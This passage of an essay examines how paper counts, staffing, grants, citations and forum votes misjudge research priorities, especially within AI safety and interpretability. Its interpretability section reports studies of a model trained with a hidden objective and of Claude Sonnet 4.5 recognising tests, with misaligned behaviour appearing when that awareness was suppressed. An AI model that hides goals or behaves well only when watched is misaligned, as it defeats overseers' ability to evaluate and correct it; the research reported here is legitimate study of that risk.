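| Interactions among several AI systems | 16.6 to 18.4 | 5 to 7 | 1.9% |
| Interpretability | 10.9 to 17.5 | 6 to 8 | 28.2% |

Interpretability has more than four times as many papers as the other three areas combined, although no interpretability area in the survey scored above 17.5. Another 12.8% of the papers are about resistance to adversarial inputs, which attackers alter slightly to fool a model, but the closest matching area in the survey scored only 9.75.

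The conference count's categories don't exactly match the ones the experts rated. The count has one heading for all of interpretability, so it doesn't show how many papers belong to the better-rated parts. Its monitoring category covers more than AI agents, and its testing category includes dangerous abilities other than weapons and hacking. The papers also go back to 2019, when several of these areas barely existed, whereas the experts were judging what more money would achieve from 2025.

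Neither source covers fairness or bias in much depth. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two largely parallel tracks of alignment research, one on deceptive AI and existential risk and the other on present harms and social bias. The conference count put ethics and fairness in a separate class, so a paper on biased hiring software doesn't count as safety. Counting both tracks as safety would change safety's share of the total and the ranking of topics.

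Counting conference papers also misses work published elsewhere. The count includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to get useful work from an AI system even if it is trying to cause harm. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual list of papers and posts, has 22 items on control for a single year. It also notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These cards routinely include tests for weapons and hacking abilities, so 2.4% surely understates the effort that goes into such tests.

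### Counts of people, money and company research

Ranking research areas by staff gives a different order from ranking them by papers. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering models and 50 to 100 on sparse coding, another branch of interpretability. But its review lists 33 outputs for reverse engineering and 44 for sparse coding. The theory of aligning multiple AI systems has only about ten people but 12 outputs, or about 1.2 per person, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for reverse engineering.

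These figures are rough. Arb Research says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the company AE Studio reported that the titles of the three outputs listed for it were made up. The staff totals are also hard to reconcile. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff, up from 300 in 2022. Arb Research counts more than 500 people on "iterative alignment" alone, because it includes the teams who adjust commercial models' behaviour after their initial training. Whether those people count as safety researchers or product developers depends on the definition used, which could change which agenda is the largest in the field.

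Grants give a different picture from the other measures. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), one researcher's dataset of the field's history, records a rise in preprints on mechanistic interpretability, the most detailed branch of interpretability, from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. It could identify only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and calculates that research attention was 37 times what this sum would predict. The gap is probably because AI companies pay many of the researchers directly and other grants go to organisations or fellowships without naming a topic. Whether interpretability looks neglected or crowded to a funder therefore depends on whether they look at grants or papers.

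Company research is especially hard to count. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify the titles of 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic. But a reader of the forum version of the analysis pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site that the count left out. At least some of the decline may therefore be due to Anthropic moving its safety posts there.

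The best count of companies' safety papers by topic is older. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, on designing systems to be safe from the start, or on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). They also saw little reason to expect companies' incentives to do this work to grow much. O'Brien's respondents ranked several multi-agent areas in the top 20, so company output and expert judgment clearly differ on multi-agent safety.

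### Why researchers work where results come easily

Several things could lead safety researchers to choose problems because they are easy to study, even when other problems matter more.

The most basic problem with these measures is that some kinds of work turn into papers more readily than others. A researcher can finish an experiment on a small, freely downloadable model in weeks and compare the result with a published benchmark. Someone who makes a data centre harder to break into may have nothing to publish, and describing the defences could help attackers. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures problems "you can write a paper on already". Early, confused work on a new problem is largely missing from any count of papers, even if funders should support it.

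Access to models also limits what academics can study. They can examine the inner workings of a small open model, but not those of a company's best unreleased system. One person interviewed by Transformer said work can feel "less relevant if you don't have model access". The same article suggests that researchers who expect human-level AI within a couple of years may feel they have no time to write papers. If so, paper counts underrepresent the priorities of the people who feel the most urgency.

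Training programmes and funders also influence which topics researchers choose. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led 48 safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation. A fellow with a few months to produce something has good reason to choose a project with established tools and an experienced mentor, and mentors tend to supervise what they already work on. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in ten. When one funder supports so many papers, several papers on the same topic may reflect a single funding decision.

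Companies have commercial reasons to prefer some topics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research, but it also makes chatbots much more pleasant to use. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was already standard practice. Most of that growth probably reflects the method's usefulness for products.

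Finally, most people who write safety papers now work outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The newcomers may care about safety just as much, but they also need to impress conference reviewers and employers who judge them as machine-learning researchers. O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders without better guidance will follow "the most visible labs or currently prevailing research paradigms", which would reinforce all of these pressures.

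An area of safety research can have many papers for several ordinary reasons other than its importance. This does not prove that any particular area gets too much work.

### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability is the obvious test case, since it has the most papers and a long-running argument about whether they are worth it.

The argument for interpretability is that an AI system hiding its goals could behave well whenever it suspected a test, so people would need to look inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field as trying to understand the computations that produce a network's abilities. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the goal to a brain scan and hoped that such methods could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

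Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding. A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity of thousands of neurons as a combination of a few "features", each of which should correspond to a recognisable concept, such as French text or an attempt to deceive.

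Critics say mechanistic interpretability has produced many papers but little improvement in safety. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that years of effort have yielded little insight into how models behave because large networks are too complex to reduce to a mechanism that people can follow. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's activity.

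Several results from 2025 support the critics on sparse autoencoders in particular:

- *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found that the method gave similarly interpretable features for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that the method has found what a trained model is really computing.
- *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that two runs of the method with different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features in one large test.
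- Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A much simpler technique, a linear probe, did better, and the team gave the research lower priority.

Defenders of interpretability mostly accept these results but dispute their implications. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no method is likely to give high confidence that a model is honest, but that interpretability is still worth having as one safeguard among several. Nanda's team later called for a "pragmatic" approach. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes this as using simple tools on specific safety problems and checking progress on measurable tasks, instead of trying to reverse engineer the whole model. The review estimates that 30 to 60 people work this way.

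Defenders of interpretability can point to practical successes. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders, and the team that failed could only talk to the model. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed that recognition with steering, which directly alters a model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour in artificial scenarios designed to elicit it rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Steering may disturb a model in other ways, which could account for some of the increase. But anyone who had looked only at the model's behaviour, without steering, would have seen no misalignment in these scenarios.

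O'Brien's respondents finished answering before the DeepMind team published its disappointing results in March 2025, yet their ratings fit the later dispute quite well. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" ranked 13th, with unusually strong agreement among the raters. Feature and circuit analysis, the attempt to identify a model's individual components, ranked 60th, with the second-highest disagreement of any area. Because there were so few raters, its score of 10.9 has a 95% interval of about 5 to 17, so the data are consistent with it being nearly useless or belonging in the top 20.

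The number of papers on a method can't settle whether it works, because the count includes papers on both sides. Arb Research's 44 outputs on sparse coding include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and the paper on features that change between runs. A dispute over whether a method works can produce as many papers as a string of successes, so a funder who saw only the total could think a method was becoming more promising when researchers were increasingly doubting it.

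### When concentration makes sense

One could reply that researchers are right to gather where they are making progress. An established area has shared software, people who can teach newcomers and known mistakes to avoid, so a new researcher may achieve more there than alone on a problem nobody knows how to start. Spreading people evenly across 105 areas would be a bad plan. Many people worked on feedback training, for example, and it changed how every major chatbot behaves.

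I think this reply is correct as far as it goes, but it depends on what the area produces. Concentration is a good sign only to the extent that the extra researchers make systems safer, whether directly or through their papers. Interpretability's practical successes so far have come mainly from using its tools to audit particular models. Consistent with this, the experts rated the tractability of validating and applying the methods at 4.00 and that of feature and circuit analysis at 3.17. The reply therefore supports moving some people within interpretability more than it supports keeping the existing mix of papers.

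Paper counts also lag behind such a move. An article accepted by a conference in 2026 may be on a topic chosen in 2024, before most of the negative results were out. A funder who wants to know what researchers think is productive now would do better to ask what they plan to start next. Even then, an area can be productive on average while one more researcher adds little to it, because the easiest problems have already been solved.

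### Citations as a sign of quality

Citations might be a better measure than a plain count of papers, since they give more weight to work that other researchers used. They would at least distinguish a paper that hundreds of people built on from one that nobody read.

Evidence from other sciences suggests that citations are a poor guide to whether a finding is true. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) used three large projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap didn't shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the papers that failed acknowledged the failure.

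Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Interesting results also attract more citations, so the papers that needed the most checking would end up with the most influence.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because a few famous papers can dominate an average and the three projects covered fewer than 150 studies. In a larger analysis, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate, and found that the estimates were unrelated to citations. Papers with more media attention had lower estimates. The study relied on predictions rather than repeat experiments, but neither result gives a funder a reason to treat a highly cited paper as more reliable.

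Errors may come to light sooner in safety research than in psychology, because other researchers can often rerun an experiment on an open model within days. However, citations in machine learning often go to a dataset or software that people used. Such citations show that the resource was convenient but are little evidence of whether it reduced any risk. Citation counts also favour formal papers. The DeepMind team announced its negative results on sparse autoencoders in a blog post, which a count of conference papers would miss, and a researcher who dropped the method after reading the post might never cite it.

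## Whether attention counts for or against a cause

More than a quarter of the safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences are about interpretability. A funder might take this as a sign that the subject matters, since so many capable people have chosen it, or as a reason to fund something else, since those people have probably already done the easiest useful work.

People also treat attention as evidence for or against whole causes, such as malaria, factory farming or AI safety. Both inferences can be correct, because a much-discussed problem may be larger than average while one more grant for it does less good than average. A funder needs to know which effect is bigger.

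### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known method for weighing the two comes from a blog post by GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, about choosing causes for large donors. GiveWell planned to ask what each problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted causes whose philanthropic funding was "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities". Low funding therefore counted in a cause's favor only relative to the size of the problem and the chances of progress.

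In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt turned this idea into the formula for marginal value that 80,000 Hours later adopted, according to the EA Forum's entry on the *ITN framework* (short for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

good done per extra dollar = scale × solvability × neglectedness

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- Solvability, another word for tractability, is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
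- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

Neglectedness can vary enormously between problems. 80,000 Hours puts global spending on health at about $300 billion a year and spending on factory farming at under $100 million. Neglectedness alone therefore favours factory farming by a factor of more than 1,000.

The formula is true by definition because its percentages cancel out. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that it therefore provides no information on its own about the prospects for future work. However, the assumption that solvability stays roughly the same as a field grows could be false. If it holds, a 1% increase in resources achieves about as much in a crowded field as in an empty one.

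### Why crowding lowers the value of the next grant

The usual reason for counting attention against a cause is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but already vigorously pursued by governments and several major foundations. A new donor is therefore less likely to find a top opportunity there.

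Cotton-Barratt explains in *Areas of endeavour* why returns might be roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces about the same benefit. Take a field with 100 equally valuable problems, in which the easiest needs one unit of work and each of the others needs 5% more than the one before. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, 200 units of work will solve 49 of them, and the next will need 11 units. After 1,000 units they will have solved 80, and the next will need 50. An extra unit of work is then worth a little over a fifth of what it was worth after 200 units. If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, Cotton-Barratt calculates that the value of an extra unit falls to about a quarter over the same range.

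The argument holds only if the problems vary enormously in difficulty and the easy ones are not systematically more or less valuable than the hard ones. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. This could be true of AI safety if a single reliable method of controlling AI systems would prevent most of the harm.

Returns may also diminish more slowly. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024) shows that if a field has a few excellent opportunities and a great many mediocre ones, in a pattern called a power law, then:

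value of the next dollar ∝ 1 / resources^η

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and η measures how fast returns fall. The foundation Open Philanthropy has used η = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic returns, as its default for grants, but it used 0.375 when modelling GiveWell's grants. If a field has ten times as much money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good when η is 1 and 42% as much when η is 0.375.

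### Papers on dung beetles and human extinction

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared how many academic papers a database listed in August 2012 for the search terms "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction had the fewest. Bostrom found it striking how little attention academics had paid to extinction compared with less important subjects.

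The comparison shows that ranking subjects by number of papers can get their order of importance badly wrong. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Bostrom chose the other three terms for being trivial. A random sample of subjects might have shown a reasonable correlation between number of papers and importance, with extinction as a large exception.

The count also surely understates the number of papers that bear on extinction, perhaps by a lot. A paper about dung beetles will almost certainly contain the words "dung beetle", but a paper about asteroid impacts, nuclear winter or engineered viruses may never mention "human extinction".

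Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* made a different objection to an earlier version of the comparison, which included snowboarding. It called Bostrom's complaint "amusingly wrong-headed" because if a topic exists, somebody will devote their life to it. This is a fair description of academia, but it only explains why there are papers about dung beetles, not why there weren't more about extinction. The same point also undermines the idea that academics' choice of subject shows what they think is important.

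Bostrom suggests several reasons for the neglect. The largest risks don't fit within one discipline or suit its standard methods, and people find it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity. The benefits of preventing extinction would also go mostly to people who don't exist yet and can't pay for it. None of these reasons implies that extinction is unimportant. But the lack of suitable methods is a reason to expect slower progress, so a subject with few papers may be both very important and hard to advance with one more grant.

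Bostrom's case for working on extinction depends much more on its scale than on its neglect. He estimates that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Someone who accepts that estimate and values future lives as much as present ones would reach the same conclusion even if there were ten times as many papers on extinction as on dung beetles.

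### When each inference wins

A simple model can show when a funder should count attention in a cause's favour. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose that the logarithm of a cause's importance rises with the logarithm of its attention at a slope b. If b is 1, ten times as much attention predicts ten times as much importance. Suppose also that resources are proportional to attention, and that marginal value is importance divided by resources, as logarithmic returns imply for equally solvable problems. Then:

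log(marginal value) = log(importance) − log(resources)

= constant + b × log(attention) − log(attention)

= constant + (b − 1) × log(attention)

Attention therefore counts in a cause's favour only if b is greater than 1. If b is 0.5, a cause with ten times as much attention as another is likely to be about 3.2 times as important (10^0.5), but an extra dollar for it is likely to do only about a third as much good (10^−0.5). In that case, a grantmaker would probably do more good by funding less popular causes, even though they are likely to be smaller problems.

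The correlations that researchers usually report aren't enough to calculate b. It equals the ordinary correlation between the two logarithms, multiplied by the spread of log importance and divided by the spread of log attention. With a correlation of 0.4 and equal spreads, b is 0.4. If importance typically varies by a factor of 100 and attention by a factor of three, the same correlation gives a b of about 1.7. A weak link between attention and importance can therefore still favour popular causes if some causes are vastly more important than others. Rank correlations help even less because they discard the spreads.

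Two of the assumptions are easy to relax. Let c be the slope of log resources on log attention. If c = 0.3, for example, ten times as much attention brings only about twice as many resources. If returns fall at the rate η, the slope of log marginal value on log attention becomes b − cη.

| Case | b | c | η | Marginal value with ten times the attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 times |
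| Attention rises less than importance | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| Attention brings few resources | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| Returns fall slowly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.3 times |

Attention predicts importance no better in the last two rows than in the first, but it counts in a cause's favour there because crowding reduces the value of further work less.

### Talk is not money

Attention is often a very poor guide to how many resources a cause receives. AI safety gets more discussion than global health on the EA Forum, but it is the more neglected of the two, because the world spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on health.

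Budgets and staff numbers are therefore better measures of crowding than votes or news stories, but they miss some of the effort, because work on one problem often helps with another. In an example from 80,000 Hours, very few institutes work directly on ageing, but a great deal of general biomedical research is relevant to it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct work and lowers the solvability score to allow for the rest, because doubling the small direct budget will achieve less if biologists elsewhere have already tried many of the promising approaches.

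### Returns in young fields

The returns to funding a neglected cause can rise before they fall. *A cause can be too neglected* describes a drawback of causes that seemingly nobody is working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. The first people to work on such a problem have no earlier research to draw on, and they probably have to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner. If the first $500,000 pays mostly for initial research and setting up the organisation, the second $500,000 may do more good.

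A field without funders can also look less promising than it is. GiveWell warned that a cause may have use for money even when no projects are ready for funding, since a funder may have to commit to it for years before good proposals appear. Early work also helps show whether the problem is more solvable than people thought, which is useful to later funders even if the first project fails.

Some projects produce almost nothing until they are complete. A campaign for a new law may achieve little until it wins over a majority of legislators. *Against neglectedness* (2017) argues that the 80,000 Hours method can't handle causes like this. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, similarly argue that charity assessment in many contexts wrongly assumes that benefits change smoothly with the size of an effort.

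Uncertainty weakens this objection. If a campaign needs between 1 and 100 units of work, and every number is equally likely, each unit has a 1% chance of being the one that succeeds. The expected benefit then rises smoothly with work, but without diminishing returns. After 50 units without success, the next unit has a 2% chance. A popular campaign could therefore be a better investment than an obscure one because of the work others have already done.

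William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a more general formula that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work (see the entry on the *ITN framework*). The formula allows for constant or rising returns, but a funder still has to find out which kind applies.

### When people have ignored a cause for good reason

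A cause may have little money because informed people examined it and found little worth doing. If all other donors were well informed and shared a funder's values, they would already have moved their money until the last dollar did equal good in every cause they supported. A small budget would then be no advantage, and causes with no money would tend to be the worst, because informed donors would have chosen not to fund them.

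Actual donors are much less consistent than this, but some of them know things that a newcomer doesn't. Suppose two causes look equally important and solvable, and one gets $10 million a year while the other gets $1 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar does ten times as much good in the smaller cause if people have overlooked it, but no good if informed people have found that further work would be useless. The smaller cause is the better choice on average unless the chance that they were right to avoid it exceeds 90%.

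Most obscure ideas are probably obscure because they aren't very good, so a funder who tries many neglected causes should expect most to fail.

A small budget can be hard to interpret, as in the case of ageing research. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, and says the field is neglected partly because many scientists think the causes of ageing are very hard to treat. Their pessimism is evidence against prioritizing the field, but the scale of the problem could still make it worthwhile.

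Neglect is a better sign of a good opportunity when the funder can identify a reason for it unrelated to how much good the work would do. 80,000 Hours suggests checking whether markets or governments have any reason to solve the problem, and whether a research question falls between two disciplines. Other people may also care less than the funder does about those who would benefit. A funder who values future generations much more than most people do should expect to find good opportunities that others have neglected.

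It also helps to know whether anyone has investigated a cause. In a small area of philanthropy, a lack of funding may mean only that nobody has spent a week looking into the cause. Funders could make neglect much easier to interpret by publishing which causes they considered and rejected, and why.

### Whether neglectedness is worth using

Some critics think funders should skip neglectedness and estimate the value of further work directly. In a short, admittedly provocative post listed on the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page, one user says the concept "has been a disaster for EA". The user argues that existing spending is only a clue to what additional money would achieve, and often a poor one because people spend so much of it badly. For example, US political campaigning is crowded, but people in effective altruism have found ways to improve its polling and message-testing. Open Philanthropy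 also funded Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design, although the world spends more than $2 trillion a year on science.

Defenders reply that these examples support looking for neglect at a finer scale. "Science" is too broad a category to be useful, and a good grant within it usually pays for something that other funders have overlooked. Neglect also matters because a direct look at a project can miss whether it needs another funder. If five other foundations are ready to fund an excellent project, a grant from a sixth may only change who pays for it.

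*Neglectedness is overrated* criticizes people in effective altruism for often treating a cause's high profile as a reason not to worry about it. Its example is a social movement that united Quakers and evangelical Christians and succeeded through sustained collective action against entrenched interests. A reader replied that time and money are limited, so people have to compare what they would achieve on a popular cause with what they would achieve on a less popular one. According to the reader, this is the usual view, and it doesn't imply that effort on popular causes is wasted.

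That reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the less popular cause would win the comparison. The movement's success doesn't show the opposite either, because a movement can achieve a lot in total while its last thousand members add very little.

*Against neglectedness* also argues that neglectedness is much weaker evidence than even a shallow investigation of the cause itself. GiveWell expected a shallow investigation to take about 20 hours, so a funder choosing among ten causes can investigate them all. Neglectedness is mainly useful for drawing up a shortlist when there are hundreds of candidates. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, describes a similar approach at Open Philanthropy, which uses the framework's three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

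### AI safety as a whole and in part

AI safety has become prominent, but by one estimate it had only about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a problem with a million staff gets the lowest neglectedness score. Prominence alone is a poor reason to think the field has enough people.

The number of staff had doubled since 2022. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else had changed, this would have halved the value of adding one more researcher. But AI systems have also become much more capable, which may have increased the expected harm and has given researchers better models to experiment on, so the value of an extra researcher could have risen even as the field grew.

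Diminishing returns also favour work that would help if dangerous systems arrive soon. If 600 people have two years to prepare, they can do 1,200 person-years of work, compared with 6,000 if they have ten years. An extra person-year would be worth about five times as much in the two-year case, provided the work could be finished in time.

80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that the framework can also compare projects within a cause. Parts of AI safety are very thinly staffed. For example, only about ten people work on the theory of aligning multiple AI systems. An assessment of this area should multiply its neglectedness by its own importance, not by the importance of AI safety as a whole. If the area accounts for a sixtieth of the problem and has a sixtieth of the staff, it is no more neglected relative to its importance than the rest of the field. 80,000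 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and that people can make a cause look more pressing by defining it narrowly.

More money for AI safety won't necessarily reach the areas where few people work. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that new funding for existential risks might go mainly to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. Safety papers concentrate on topics with ready-made tools, which suggests that something similar can happen within a single risk.

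The lack of attention to research on preventing AI from concentrating power may well count in favour of funding it. The Delphi panel considered the risk severe, and the companies that might gain power have little reason to study it. But too few specialists rated this research in the later survey to show how solvable specialists think the problem is. A funder could start with a short investigation and a small exploratory grant, then decide whether the area needs a larger programme.

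## How rankings by attention alter what they measure, and what can correct them

Rankings by attention can change what they measure. Readers vote for posts that already have votes, authors write more of whatever scores well, and a warning that enough people hear can prevent the harm it describes. Similarly, a grant can make a neglected area less neglected, because other researchers notice where the money is going.

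### Votes attract votes

Forum readers usually see a post's score before they vote on it. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much this affects votes in a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments a false upvote, gave others a false downvote, and left the rest alone as a control. Users rated the 101,281 comments in the experiment 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

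A false upvote made the next person who saw the comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted some more downvotes, but other users more than offset these with extra upvotes. MIT News reports that herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those of economics, IT, general news or "fun".

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied how such effects build up. They had 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, listen to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly split the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded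 each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight worlds were independent repeats of the same process.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, meaning those that independent listeners downloaded most, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads in a second experiment, instead of scattering them over a grid, success became even more unequal and harder to predict.

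*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed them an inverted ranking of the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered.

A forum's front page works much like the second experiment, because posts with more karma stay near the top for longer. Suppose two equally good posts come out at the same time, and 5% of the people who see either one upvote it. After an hour, one happens to have six votes and the other three. The site puts the first near the top, where another 1,000 people see it, and the second lower down, where another 200 do. They finish with 56 votes and 13. If the visible score also makes readers 32% more likely to upvote the leader, it finishes with 72. Most of the gap in this example comes from the order of the list, so hiding the scores but keeping the order would only reduce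 it from 59 votes to 43.

The experiments probably show the direction of the effect on specialist forums but not its size. Comments on the news site got only about three ratings each, so one false vote was a large part of what people saw. One vote has less effect on a post with 80 karma, though an early strong vote from an experienced LessWrong user can add 9 points at once. Specialists also know more about the work they are judging than a teenager knows about unknown bands. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from participants with quite different backgrounds and tastes, but those participants weren't experts judging work in their own field.

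Muchnik and colleagues found herding in discussions of politics but not of IT. If posts about the community are more like politics and technical posts are more like IT, herding would add to the advantage that community posts already have. That is only a guess, since they didn't establish why the topics differed.

A direct test on LessWrong covered only 17 new posts. In 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LW anchoring experiment*, used a coin flip to decide whether an early comment on each post would begin with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason. A month later, posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, or 33 without one extremely popular post, and those with a negative comment averaged 21. The difference was not statistically significant with or without that post, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

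Some voters try to correct a post's score instead of reinforcing it. A moderator on the EA Forum said they might downvote a short post at 60 points but leave the same post alone at 1, because they would be judging whether the current total was too high. If everyone voted like this, a score would settle near what the typical voter thought it should be. But the moderator was replying to a user who had noticed the opposite habit of voting more readily in the direction of the existing score.

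### Authors write what scores well

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. LessWrong demonstrated this in April 2022, when it turned an April Fools' joke into a week-long experiment, paying users a dollar for each point on a comment and several dollars for each point on a post.

One of the top earners explained their strategy in *How I got so much GHT* (Good Heart Tokens, the week's currency). They wrote only about things they already knew well, mostly their job in software engineering, and spent an hour or two on each post. They avoided controversial subjects, and specialist ones because people probably don't upvote what they don't understand. This ruled out AI safety, one of the main subjects on the site.

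The week also had good effects. Several users finished drafts they had left for months, and some readers were delighted with the results. But another user complained that the money had produced a lot of bad posts, and a few felt less like commenting. Nobody seems to have measured the quality of the posts, so these are only impressions. The organisers expected that paying for votes for months or years would make the site worse.

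Karma is a weaker incentive than cash, but it rewards the same choices. Suppose a researcher can spend ten hours writing either five broad posts that get 20 points each or one technical post that gets 30. The broad posts earn 100 points in total, so a researcher who wants a high score should write them even if the technical post would do ten times as much good. As more authors make this choice, a high score becomes weaker evidence that a post is valuable.

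### When a warning prevents the harm

Justified attention can also look mistaken afterwards. If people take precautions after a warning and nothing happens, a later reviewer may decide that the warning was a false alarm.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, provide a recent test. They could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using AI models. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on 17 October 2026 and that the PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October. Many websites went offline as a precaution.

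By the next day, the security company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). A day later, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that criminals had joined in with a network of hijacked devices, but there was still no confirmed break-in. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation.

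It is unclear how much the alarm did to prevent attacks. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and the fixes closed the flaws on any server that installed them. But the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. Some attackers may also have got in unnoticed, since a few days is a short time to find a careful intruder.

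The alarm may not have been the only thing that limited the damage. The PHP team fixed only versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that many servers run outdated versions. If those servers were still vulnerable, attackers had plenty of targets left, so either the attack was difficult or filters blocked malicious requests before they reached the servers. The publicity may even have increased the danger for a while, because mass attempts began shortly after the patches came out, and attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

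The lack of mass attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the flaws were equally likely to be easy or hard to exploit. If they were hard, the chance of mass attacks within a week was 2%. If they were easy, it was 90% without patching and 20% with it. After a quiet week with patching, the chance that the flaws were easy is still 45%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45

Without patching, a quiet week would have cut it to about 9%. The BSI's technical judgement is therefore much better evidence than the quiet week that the flaws were hard to exploit.

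People whose warnings turn out to be wrong can also misuse this argument by claiming they prevented the disaster. To guard against both mistakes, forecasters can record in advance how much harm they expect if nobody responds, as the Delphi panel did in its "business as usual" scenario. They then need a way to observe what happens without a response. Decoy servers provide this for software flaws, and tests of AI models with their safeguards switched off provide it for some AI risks, but nothing comparable exists for power centralization.

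### Changing what readers see

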